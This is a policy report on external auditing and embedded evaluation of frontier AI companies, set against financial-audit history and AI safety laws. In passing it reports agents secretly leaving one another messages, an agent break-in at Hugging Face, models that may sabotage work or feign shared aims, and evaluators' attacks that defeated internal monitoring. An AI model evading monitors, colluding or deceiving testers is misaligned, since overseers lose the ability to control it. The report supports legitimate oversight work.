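Financial auditors have had good standards for decades and have still failed badly. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, it paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen could therefore end up auditing work it had helped design, and it risked losing large fees if it upset its client.

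The US Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which barred auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). This nonprofit registers firms that audit public companies, inspects samples of their work and can discipline them. Public companies and brokers pay for it through compulsory fees, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government regulator, oversees its budget.

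Under the PCAOB, companies still pay their auditors, and the board's inspectors have repeatedly found careless work and too much attention to procedure. Audits also have a poor record of detecting deliberate fraud. Auditors promise only reasonable assurance, but many people think a clean audit means there was no fraud. Calling a model "safe" in a headline after a three-week AAL-1 audit would be the same mistake.

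Inspection gives auditors a reason, independent of their clients, to be careful. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) proposed a European body to set standards for AI evaluations because none existed to ensure their quality. Brundage and colleagues want an equivalent of the PCAOB for AI, with many board members from outside both the AI and auditing industries. Kalkar and colleagues propose that inspectors examine a random selection of audits, plus any that had especially serious consequences or prompted credible complaints. Auditors would have to redo poor work at their own expense and would lose new assignments after serious failures.

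### Secrecy, expertise and box-ticking

Each extra person with access to a model's weights is another target for thieves, and an auditor who works for several rivals may carry ideas between them. Companies already manage similar risks when they show confidential information to a potential buyer. Secure rooms and monitored sessions would help with both outside and internal auditors, and the auditors could divide the most sensitive material among themselves. Some risk would remain, so secrecy is a good reason not to give every auditor the weights, but a poor reason to stop auditors from reading minutes or interviewing staff.

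A company might still use secrecy as an excuse. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that a company objecting to a request should have to offer an alternative, and that an arbitrator should make the final decision. If the evidence remains inadequate, the auditor should report that as a finding. Brundage and colleagues go further and say that an auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason.

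The shortage of experts is harder to fix. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised nonprofits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety assessment. Demand is about to grow. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to be audited every year by competent people who are financially independent of them. Strict independence rules make the shortage worse because many of the best-qualified people have worked for these companies or own shares in them.

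One compromise is to let a recent employee do a narrow technical job under an independent lead auditor. Accounting firms could also work with AI specialists, and academics could train as auditors. Brundage and colleagues think there could soon be enough people for broad coverage at the lower levels, but not at AAL-3 or AAL-4. Auditing the leading companies properly would be better than requiring an audit of every company and accepting whatever auditors could produce.

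Even a well-staffed audit system could fail if audits become box-ticking. If auditors always run the same tests, companies will learn to pass them, whether or not their models become safer. Brundage and colleagues recommend keeping an audit's goals stable while changing its methods as AI changes, and keeping some tests private. Inspectors could also test the auditors. Kalkar and colleagues suggest borrowing from forensic laboratories, where examiners may receive simulated cases among their real ones without knowing which are which. An inspector could similarly give AI auditors a model with a planted flaw and see which auditors find it.

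## Evaluators working inside the laboratories: terms and findings

During 2026, several frontier companies gave outside evaluators access to internal models, records and staff, and some evaluators worked in the companies' offices. Most of the published results come from METR, the nonprofit that measured how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. These results are the best evidence so far of what outsiders can learn during development and how much of it a company will let them make public.

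### METR's exercise at four companies

From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR studied whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used for their own work could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought. Each also provided non-public information about what the model could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was progressing.

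METR assessed companies rather than models because a model's abilities are only part of this risk. An agent that could hide from one company's monitoring software might set off an alarm within minutes at another. METR therefore sorted its evidence under means (what harm the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the company's safeguards would stop them). Assessing companies also meant METR did not have to wait for a model release. It intends the exercise to be repeatable at regular intervals and tentatively planned another for late 2026.

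METR first wrote a private report for each of the four companies. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a single public report about all four. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it, which METR considered a meaningful improvement on some of its earlier agreements. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

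METR openly described the concessions it had made to carry out the exercise. Any company could leave without the public finding out until it approved the use of its information. A company with an alarming private report could therefore have withdrawn, and outsiders cannot tell whether a fifth company did. METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little to do with the main question.

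METR says it needs good working relationships with the companies and that this need influenced its decisions. One reader commented below the summary, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That seems right for an exercise that any participant could leave without penalty.

### The agreements of October and November

In September, as part of a plan to slow frontier development, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September. Both companies had also signed a White House accord in which, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators.

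Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving this access to six people from METR, whom it compared to resident bank examiners. They have company hardware and a place to work, and can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team (春夏冬, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the company can require them to remove certain sensitive findings. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. Its evaluators other than METR get less access and narrower rights to publish.

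A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. OpenAI set a separate scope for each organisation. Some terms come from the evaluators' own announcements, including Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes several others. A dash in the table marks missing information.

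| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research | OpenAI and Goodfire | OpenAI and METR | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six | – | – | – |
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | – | – | Six weeks from early December |
| Scope | Risk assessments | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; later, its monitoring | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
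| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessment team | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and staff | Internal workings of models | Checkpoints, training and test transcripts, and monitoring records for that run | A handful of models with chains of thought; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Payment | None for the assessment published in November; free use of models | – | – | – | None; OpenAI covers computing costs |
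| Conflict rules | Evaluators should hold no shares in the company or depend on it | Disclosure and cooling-off periods | Disclosure and cooling-off periods | Disclosure and cooling-off periods | The same, and OpenAI approves each person |
| Redaction | Narrow redactions, no veto | Confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information | Confidential information | Non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
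| Publication delay | – | OpenAI may request one | OpenAI may request one | OpenAI may request one | OpenAI may request one |
| Disputes | – | OpenAI's common procedure | OpenAI's common procedure | OpenAI's common procedure | OpenAI executives, then the Safety and Security Committee |

METR's team at Anthropic can look around and decide what seems worrying, whereas each organisation at OpenAI starts from an agreed question and gets what OpenAI thinks that question requires. An evaluator can still have considerable freedom within its question. For example, METR can set its own priorities when it searches OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed.

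Apollo's assignment covers more of development than the other assignments do. It will check four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting the people and systems meant to control them, that strong tests do not provoke such behaviour, that it has not happened during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. To check the first claim, Apollo will get checkpoints, training data and records of the changes staff made during training. This is fairly close to the training-run assessment Apollo proposed earlier in the year.

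Apollo may also talk to employees, but it cannot publish what they say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the team ignored an alarm in October. If OpenAI refuses to confirm this and no log records it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how this limits its conclusions, but not what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI from mistaken gossip, but it also makes interviews least useful when there is no written record, which is when they are most needed.

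The most important restriction on Transluce is that it cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will have access to at least one. If Transluce found that such a model behaved like the one behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, it could not tell the public. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee would still find out, because it receives Transluce's unredacted report. Transluce can also take disputes directly to the committee. The committee therefore has a source of information about OpenAI's models that does not pass through the company's managers.

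Goodfire's work is harder to describe as oversight. Its main readers are OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to make models safer, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Helping a training team find faults is useful, but it mostly improves the company's supervision of its models. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, and he cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

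### A claim that rested on a small survey

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what an outside reader can add to a company's argument. The first review to distinguish sharply between a conclusion and the evidence for it appeared in May 2026. Anthropic had argued in February that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. The argument relied heavily on a survey of 16 staff about how they used the model.

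METR (2026) reviewed the report, non-public material from Anthropic, and information from an earlier review. It concluded that the survey was of little use for judging the overall level of risk because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and the framing was poor. METR's earlier research had also shown that people answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

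A survey of 16 people can establish little. If a company picks 16 employees at random and none of them thinks the model could replace a junior researcher, the result is still consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with about 17% of all staff thinking it could. If one of the 16 did not answer, the figure rises to 18%. The miscount therefore made little statistical difference, but it favoured the company, and an ordinary reader of the report could not have caught it.

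METR also found a gap in Anthropic's reasoning, which focused on whether a model could fully automate research. A model could greatly speed up research, and add to the danger, well before that point.

METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low. It based this on its own tests of the model and on the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic prepared changes to the report, and METR reviewed those too. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report still relied substantially on non-public evidence, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

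Similarly, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage the work people gave it, then reviewed a revised version that Anthropic sent on 3 March. Such cases suggest that companies correct their documents when competent reviewers read them closely.

### A misalignment claim that METR could only partly check

By August, Anthropic was making the broader claim that its models, as of July, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment in high-stakes settings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's assessment in October. The reviewers relied entirely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had engaged them before it announced employee-like access, under older terms that allowed it to block the review altogether. It made no redactions, and METR changed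 none of its conclusions while Anthropic was checking the text.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to its safeguards and alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

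The evaluators were not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk, so their agreement with the company is limited reassurance. If evaluators would probably endorse the company's claim whether the risk was low or high, their endorsement should change a reader's estimate only slightly. Suppose, using invented percentages, that they would endorse the claim 90% of the time if the risk were low and 60% of the time if it were high. A reader who initially thought there was a 10% chance that the risk was high should still think there is about a 7% chance after reading a favourable review.

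An argument based on weak capabilities also stops being valid as models improve. If METR is right about why the risk was low in July, the same safeguards might be inadequate for a model released a few months later.

### The speed of research, and the missing evidence

METR's November assessment of research speed at Anthropic drew on much more information. METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their combined effort at about two and a half full-time people, or roughly half a year of one person's work over the 11 weeks. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

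The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was less certain about the speedup in overall progress, and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

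METR was even less certain about the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic was moving at twice its old speed, it would have been moving at about 1.2 times its old speed without AI. But METR thought other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. The lower estimate of 1.4, from the comparison that included other companies' models, may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or that its models were less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' were.

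Readers cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. It said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The concern is reasonable, since a detailed account of how one company doubled its speed might help others do the same. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard even to describe without revealing what they covered. Much of the redacted evidence was also ambiguous, so other experts might have interpreted it differently.

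The House of Commons business committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter dated 4 December, White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but refused to give the committee the full report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The commercial explanation for withholding information is weaker here than for the public report, because a parliamentary committee is not a competitor and can take evidence in private, though members or staff might still leak it.

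METR's access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private estimates that careful readers of the company's documents could not have found. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that Anthropic was less sure in private. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

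The difference was small but not trivial. In a separate review published the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anyone who read only the public sentence would have had little reason to suspect this.

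### Is METR independent enough?

A month before Anthropic opened its offices to METR, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not a meaningful check because it was too closely tied to Anthropic, had too few staff, and had no authority that Anthropic could not take away.

METR itself has disclosed the evidence for the first charge. It says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks this understates the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw, and Gyges argues that METR would probably have to do the same by that standard.

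As safeguards, METR can point to its funding from donations and its policy of disclosing any conflict of interest it cannot remove, both stated on its page *About METR*. It has also published unwelcome findings, including that Anthropic had miscounted a survey answer, which an evaluator that wanted only to please the company would be unlikely to do. But such findings don't show that friendship has no influence, because friendship is more likely to affect what an evaluator doesn't think to ask. METR also uses access and free tokens from AI companies for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations, which is arguably the kind of operational dependence that Anthropic says evaluators should avoid.

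The criticism about staffing is partly out of date. METR's *Updates* reports that METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it can afford to hire. But experienced people are harder to find than money, and METR is now assessing Anthropic and OpenAI at the same time. Six people cannot follow everything that happens at a frontier company, so they will have to choose what to ignore.

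Nobody has a good answer to the third charge. Anthropic's promise not to veto publication protects METR's findings once they are made, but METR works inside the company at Anthropic's discretion. Amodei's proposal to make embedded evaluators compulsory would change that if a legislature adopted it.

METR might reply that Gyges is holding it to a standard it never claimed to meet. An older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, says that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. In September, Cotra (2026), who writes about AI risk, wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that she thinks evaluators may one day verify companies' commitments or audit their safety policies. She considers it premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" while companies make few standardised claims and nobody has a settled way to measure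 whether an AI might try to escape human control.

Cotra's argument makes redaction look worse. There is no settled test that would let an evaluator report a pass or a fail that most people could accept. The evaluator's conclusion is therefore a judgement, and outsiders need to see the evidence to assess it. Readers of the November assessment had to trust METR's judgement on the redacted material.

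Access also creates a security risk on the evaluator's side. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models and spent a substantial amount of its credits. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security afterwards. The newer agreements reduce this risk by having evaluators work on the companies' equipment.

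### OpenAI's promise of employee-like access

Researchers who compared OpenAI's November terms with Altman's September promise were disappointed. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve the company before having a substantive conversation.

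Von Arx objects on practical grounds, because employees can tell evaluators about problems the evaluators would not have known to look for, and messages between colleagues show what people were worried about before anyone wrote an official account. An evaluator reading the right Slack channel at OpenAI in May might have learned of the messages that agents were leaving for one another, which an evaluator limited to approved tests and people probably would have missed.

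Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. In late September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that meaningful testing requires access equivalent to an employee's, but seven weeks later Apollo accepted less. This is not necessarily inconsistent, since Apollo calls the project a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations and secured the right to explain the limits publicly.

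OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and have a way to get official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurance, said the company was giving evaluators deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz accepts that the pilots are valuable and voluntary and that the partners are credible, but he concludes that the pilots do not meet Altman's commitment. Both judgements seem fair, and OpenAI could answer the criticism by widening access in the fuller assessment that Transluce expects to carry out in early 2027.

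OpenAI dismissed three researchers accused of sharing information with METR, an accusation they dispute. A company has to be able to discipline people who give away secrets, even to an organisation it works with. But other employees may now wonder whether it is safe to speak to an evaluator, and an approved list does not help employees who are not on it. OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by telling all its staff in writing which safety concerns they may discuss with embedded evaluators without asking first.

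### What insiders had missed

The clearest practical successes came from two three-week exercises in which evaluators tried to defeat a company's monitoring. In the first, a METR employee attacked some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had done the same at OpenAI, with similar results. These findings are easier to trust than a general judgement about risk because the company can reproduce a vulnerability and then fix it.

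In less than a month, one or two people with proper access found faults at both companies that the companies' own security staff had missed. These faults suggest that neither company's monitoring had been tested hard before. A longer visit would not necessarily find everything.

It is too early to judge the agreements. METR began its study of research speed two months before Anthropic announced employee-like access, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it. The October agreement allows only narrow redactions, so METR's next report on Anthropic will be a better test of what the company will let the public see. Transluce's work was due to start only in early December, and Apollo's will continue into 2027.

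All the companies involved also volunteered. They chose when to let evaluators in, and OpenAI approves the individuals from Transluce. A company with something serious to hide would be less likely to agree, so good behaviour by these companies is weak evidence about those that have not invited anyone. These cases also don't show what would happen if an evaluator found something serious enough to warrant stopping a training run. METR's harshest findings so far have led Anthropic to revise documents, a much smaller step than stopping a run.

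## What should be documented at each stage

Even an evaluator working inside the company depends on its records. Before Apollo can publish, for example, it may need records to back up what OpenAI's staff tell it. The records that staff and software keep therefore limit what outsiders can check months later.

### What a record is for

People keep records of AI development to support decisions, let others verify claims, reconstruct failures, and inform the public, but one document rarely serves all four purposes.

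When OpenAI was deciding whether to resume cybersecurity tests after the outage of 4 July 2026, the decision-makers needed a page or two, within hours, on what the agents had done, what staff did not yet know and what could go wrong. Anyone verifying that OpenAI had closed the known weaknesses would need the underlying evidence, including whatever the short version left out. After the break-in at Hugging Face, investigators needed the messages that agents had been leaving one another since May. Nobody could have known in May which messages would matter, so only software that logged everything was sure to keep the right ones. The public needed a readable account that would not help future attackers.

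The purposes also conflict over timing and candour. A system card comes out with the model, too late to inform the decision to train it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) warns that pressure to publish details of internal governance could discourage a company from examining its own practices closely, since it might have to disclose what it found. An engineer will probably describe a weak safeguard more frankly to a few colleagues than to the public.

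Separate documents make sense, but readers need to be able to trace one to another. If a system card reports that a model deceived its testers in 0.7% of tests, the company should attach an identifier to that figure so that an evaluator can find the checkpoint, the test and the raw results. Without it, the evaluator can check only that the figure matches the one in the company's other documents.

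The table shows one workable set of records. It combines published proposals with the usual division of labour between managers, a risk function and internal audit.

| Stage | Record | Author | Readers | Must exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Run plan | Research lead | Whoever approves the run, risk function, internal audit | Before the company commits the computing power |
| Training | Log of data, changes and anomalies | Training team, with routine entries by software | Risk function, internal audit, embedded evaluators | The same day |
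| Training | Checkpoint test results | Testers outside the training team | As for the log, plus whoever can stop the run | Before the next planned checkpoint |
| Internal deployment | Internal-use report | Risk function | Board, regulator, evaluators; a summary for the public | Before first use, then at least every 90 days |
| Release | Risk report | Risk function | Board, outside reviewers; a redacted version for the public | Before the release decision |
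| Release | Approval record, including dissent | Whoever decides | Board, internal audit, regulator | Before the release |
| Release | System card | Research and product teams | Customers, researchers, the public | On the day of release |
| Afterwards | Incident report | Head of the response | Risk function and board, then regulator and anyone harmed | A first version within a day or two |
| Afterwards | Correction | Author of the original | Everyone who received the original | As soon as the company confirms the error |

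### Planning and training

The plan for a training run should state what the model is for, what it will probably be able to do, how much computing power the run will use and what would make the company stop it. Staff need to write the stopping conditions before the run begins, because almost any result can look good enough to continue once the company has spent two months and a lot of money on it.

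A written forecast of capability is useful for a similar reason. Suppose the team predicts in its plan that the model will score 60% on a coding test, but a checkpoint halfway through training scores 75%. The gap justifies a review even if 75% is well below any danger threshold, because it shows that the team does not understand the run as well as it thought.

A plan for a training run should record compute efficiency as well as the number of operations. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking compute efficiency, the yearly reduction in the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. If the computing power needed halves in a year, a run of 10^26 operations can achieve roughly what 2 × 10^26 achieved the year before, so the number of operations alone would understate the new model's performance.

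During training, the most valuable record is probably a dated log of changes to data and method, showing what staff changed, why, who agreed, and which checkpoints came before and after. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, report that Anthropic accidentally trained against its models' chains of thought on at least two occasions, affecting Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Such training can make the reasoning more reassuring without changing how the model behaves, so anyone who read the reasoning as evidence of what the model intended needed to know about it. Anthropic said it was uncertain how far the Mythos incident had affected that model's reasoning. A log entry stating what each scoring program could see would have made the mistake easier to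 find and date, though it would not have prevented it.

The log should also name the sources of training data, including other models. If a company discovers that one of its models had been sabotaging its work, it will need to know which later models were trained on that model's output.

Delaney and colleagues want a low threshold for logging anomalies, so that the record includes unauthorised actions and odd behaviour that did no harm. This will produce many trivial entries. Someone has to sort them, and the log should record who did so and what they concluded, which was the step missing at OpenAI in May.

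### Internal deployment

The public knows least about internal deployment, which can last months. Delaney and colleagues say OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it. Anthropic used an early version of Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing the model.

In a paper for a 2026 workshop on AI governance, Charnock and colleagues list what companies should disclose about this stage. Their list covers any model that a company uses for "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data or testing other models, even if the public can also use it. This scope seems right, since a model with access to a company's training code can do damage that a customer's copy cannot.

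The questions cover capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance. A company would state how its internal models relate to its public ones, how the internal models score on tests of AI research, and what share of internal computing they use. It would describe the internal models' tasks and whether agents usually work without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days. It would explain how it monitors the models and whether it has tried to defeat its own monitoring. It would also list forbidden uses and say roughly how many staff have access.

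Charnock and colleagues would start with four disclosures that they think offer the most benefit for the least burden:

- which worrying behaviours the company looks for and how it plans to respond;
- how far its internal models differ from its public ones in relevant abilities, such as cyberattack;
- what safeguards apply to the internal models;
- what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and by what method.

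For the last item, how staff review changes matters as much as the proportion they review. A company whose staff glance at 95% of changes may catch fewer problems than one whose staff study the riskiest 20%.

Charnock and colleagues prefer that companies put this information in a separate report rather than a system card. A system card would be convenient, but it might leave out research use that did not contribute to a released model. Companies would issue the separate report every 90 days or whenever their use of internal models changes significantly, whichever comes sooner. Charnock and colleagues leave it to others to define "significant".

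Delaney and colleagues come closer to a definition. They ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. It covers both misbehaving models and malicious employees, under the headings of means, motive and opportunity, which METR also used. Evidence about a model's means includes its scores on tests of research and hacking. To assess motive, staff can use "honeypots", situations in which a model appears to have a chance to misbehave unobserved. For opportunity, the company would report what the model has permission to do, how much of its code goes into use without human review, and what fraction of known bad behaviour the monitors catch.

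The strength of these arguments changes over time in different ways. A claim that a model lacks the means to cause harm weakens each time the model improves. A claim that it lacks the opportunity is strongest when people regularly try to break the controls. Delaney and colleagues expect motive to matter most in the long run, although it is the hardest to measure because a model may only pretend to share its developer's aims.

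A company would have to update the report within 14 days if any of the three factors had become worse since the last safety case, or after a serious and unforeseen incident. If nothing had changed, a short quarterly report would be enough. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI was running tests without some of its usual protections, which would probably have brought the research model within the guide's scope. But if the 14 days had started with the outage of 4 July, OpenAI would have had until 18 July to update the report, eight days after agents first got into Hugging Face's servers. A report within 14 days can inform a regulator, but the company needs much faster reporting for its own decisions.

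The guide's safety standard is also debatable. A company would have to show that its internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of publicly available AI systems. If competitors release more dangerous models, the baseline rises, and each company can justify riskier internal use. Charnock and colleagues anticipate a similar problem, in which a company defends its weak governance by pointing to a competitor's weaker governance. A fixed limit on total risk would avoid this, but someone would have to set the limit.

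### Measuring how much research AI does

A description of internal use should include how much of the research is done by AI. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, reasoning that no single one is reliable but several together can give a fair picture. Five come from experiments, such as instructing a model to sabotage research and counting how often the company's systems catch it. Two come from staff surveys. Three come from daily operations: how researchers spend their time, how many defects AI-generated work contains, and how often AI systems try to subvert the research. The remaining four cover the number of researchers, the division of computing power, the share of research spending that goes to computing, and the actions AI systems may take without human approval.

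Several of these metrics track what Chan and colleagues call the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. They use "oversight" for any informed human control of the research, including supervision by the company's own staff. Suppose that 3,000 of the AI-written changes in a week need careful human review and staff properly review 2,400 of them, leaving a gap of 600. If AI output doubles and staff properly review 2,600 changes, the company can truthfully report that it is reviewing more code, but the gap has grown to 3,400. A useful record therefore has to include both the number of changes that need review and the number properly reviewed.

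Other metrics are easier to collect but harder to interpret. If a company spends $8 billion on computing and $2 billion on researchers, computing accounts for 80% of the total. A rise to 90% might mean that AI is replacing researchers, or only that the company has bought a lot of chips.

Chan and colleagues suggest that companies begin by surveying how much AI influences high-stakes decisions, recording researchers' time, and listing AI permissions. They think governments should build systems for confidential reporting and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. Outsiders can estimate a few figures, such as the number of researchers, from public sources. Confidentiality also has a safety rationale. Charnock and colleagues fear that if one company is known to have moved its computing power to internal research, its competitors could feel pressure to do the same.

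*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that Chan and colleagues offer no clear cutoff for excessive automation, and that the companies reporting automation metrics have not proposed thresholds that would trigger limits. Until someone does, a company can report a steep rise in automation every quarter without any obligation to respond. The metrics also don't show whether staff still understand the work.

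### Release and afterwards

By release, a company should have the evidence from every earlier stage, but the risk report and system card don't normally list who approved the release or who objected. A separate approval record should name the person who decided, state what they had read, and include any objection in the dissenter's own words, with a reply. If the objection later proves correct, investigators can tell whether the company was unaware of the problem or knew about it and accepted it.

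Delaney and colleagues would require the risk report to include the strongest counterarguments to its own conclusion. They also want companies to explain omissions. METR did this in its assessment of GPT-5, stating that the model's limited ability to act on its own made certain sabotage tests unnecessary. Without such an explanation, readers cannot tell whether evaluators skipped a test for good reason or never thought of it.

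After release, the company needs records of incidents and corrections. An incident report should begin with what staff knew at the time, and the company should keep that first version when it revises the report. Early guesses are often wrong, but investigators need them to understand why people acted as they did. A correction should go to everyone who relied on the original. If the company finds that it miscounted its test results, it should tell the outside reviewers, the regulator and the public, and leave the old figure visible beside the new one.

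### What the law requires

California's SB 53 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act are very similar. Both require the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model. SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026).

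The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The safety and security chapter of its code of practice sets out a detailed way to comply. The code binds only companies that have signed it, but others must still show that they comply with the Act. The table lists the Act's thresholds, dates and fines as adopted in 2024.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
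|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers with a model trained on more than 10^26 operations and annual revenue above $500 million | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
| Plan for a training run | None | None | Light evaluations from the model's conception (code) |
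| Training records | None | None | Technical documentation for the EU's AI Office on request; a public summary of training content |
| Internal use | Confidential summary of any risk assessment, normally every three months, to the Office of Emergency Services | The same, to the Department of Financial Services | Description of the model's use, including in developing or testing other models, to the AI Office (code) |
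| Release | Public summary of risk assessments, results and outside evaluators' involvement | The same | Detailed justification for accepting the risk (code) |
| Name of approver, dissent | None | None | No general duty to publish either |
| Incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same danger | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity (code) |
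| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American laws contain almost nothing on planning and training. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement before developing a frontier model in the state. The statement must identify the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. The regulator may ask for more, but the law itself requires no information about the model.

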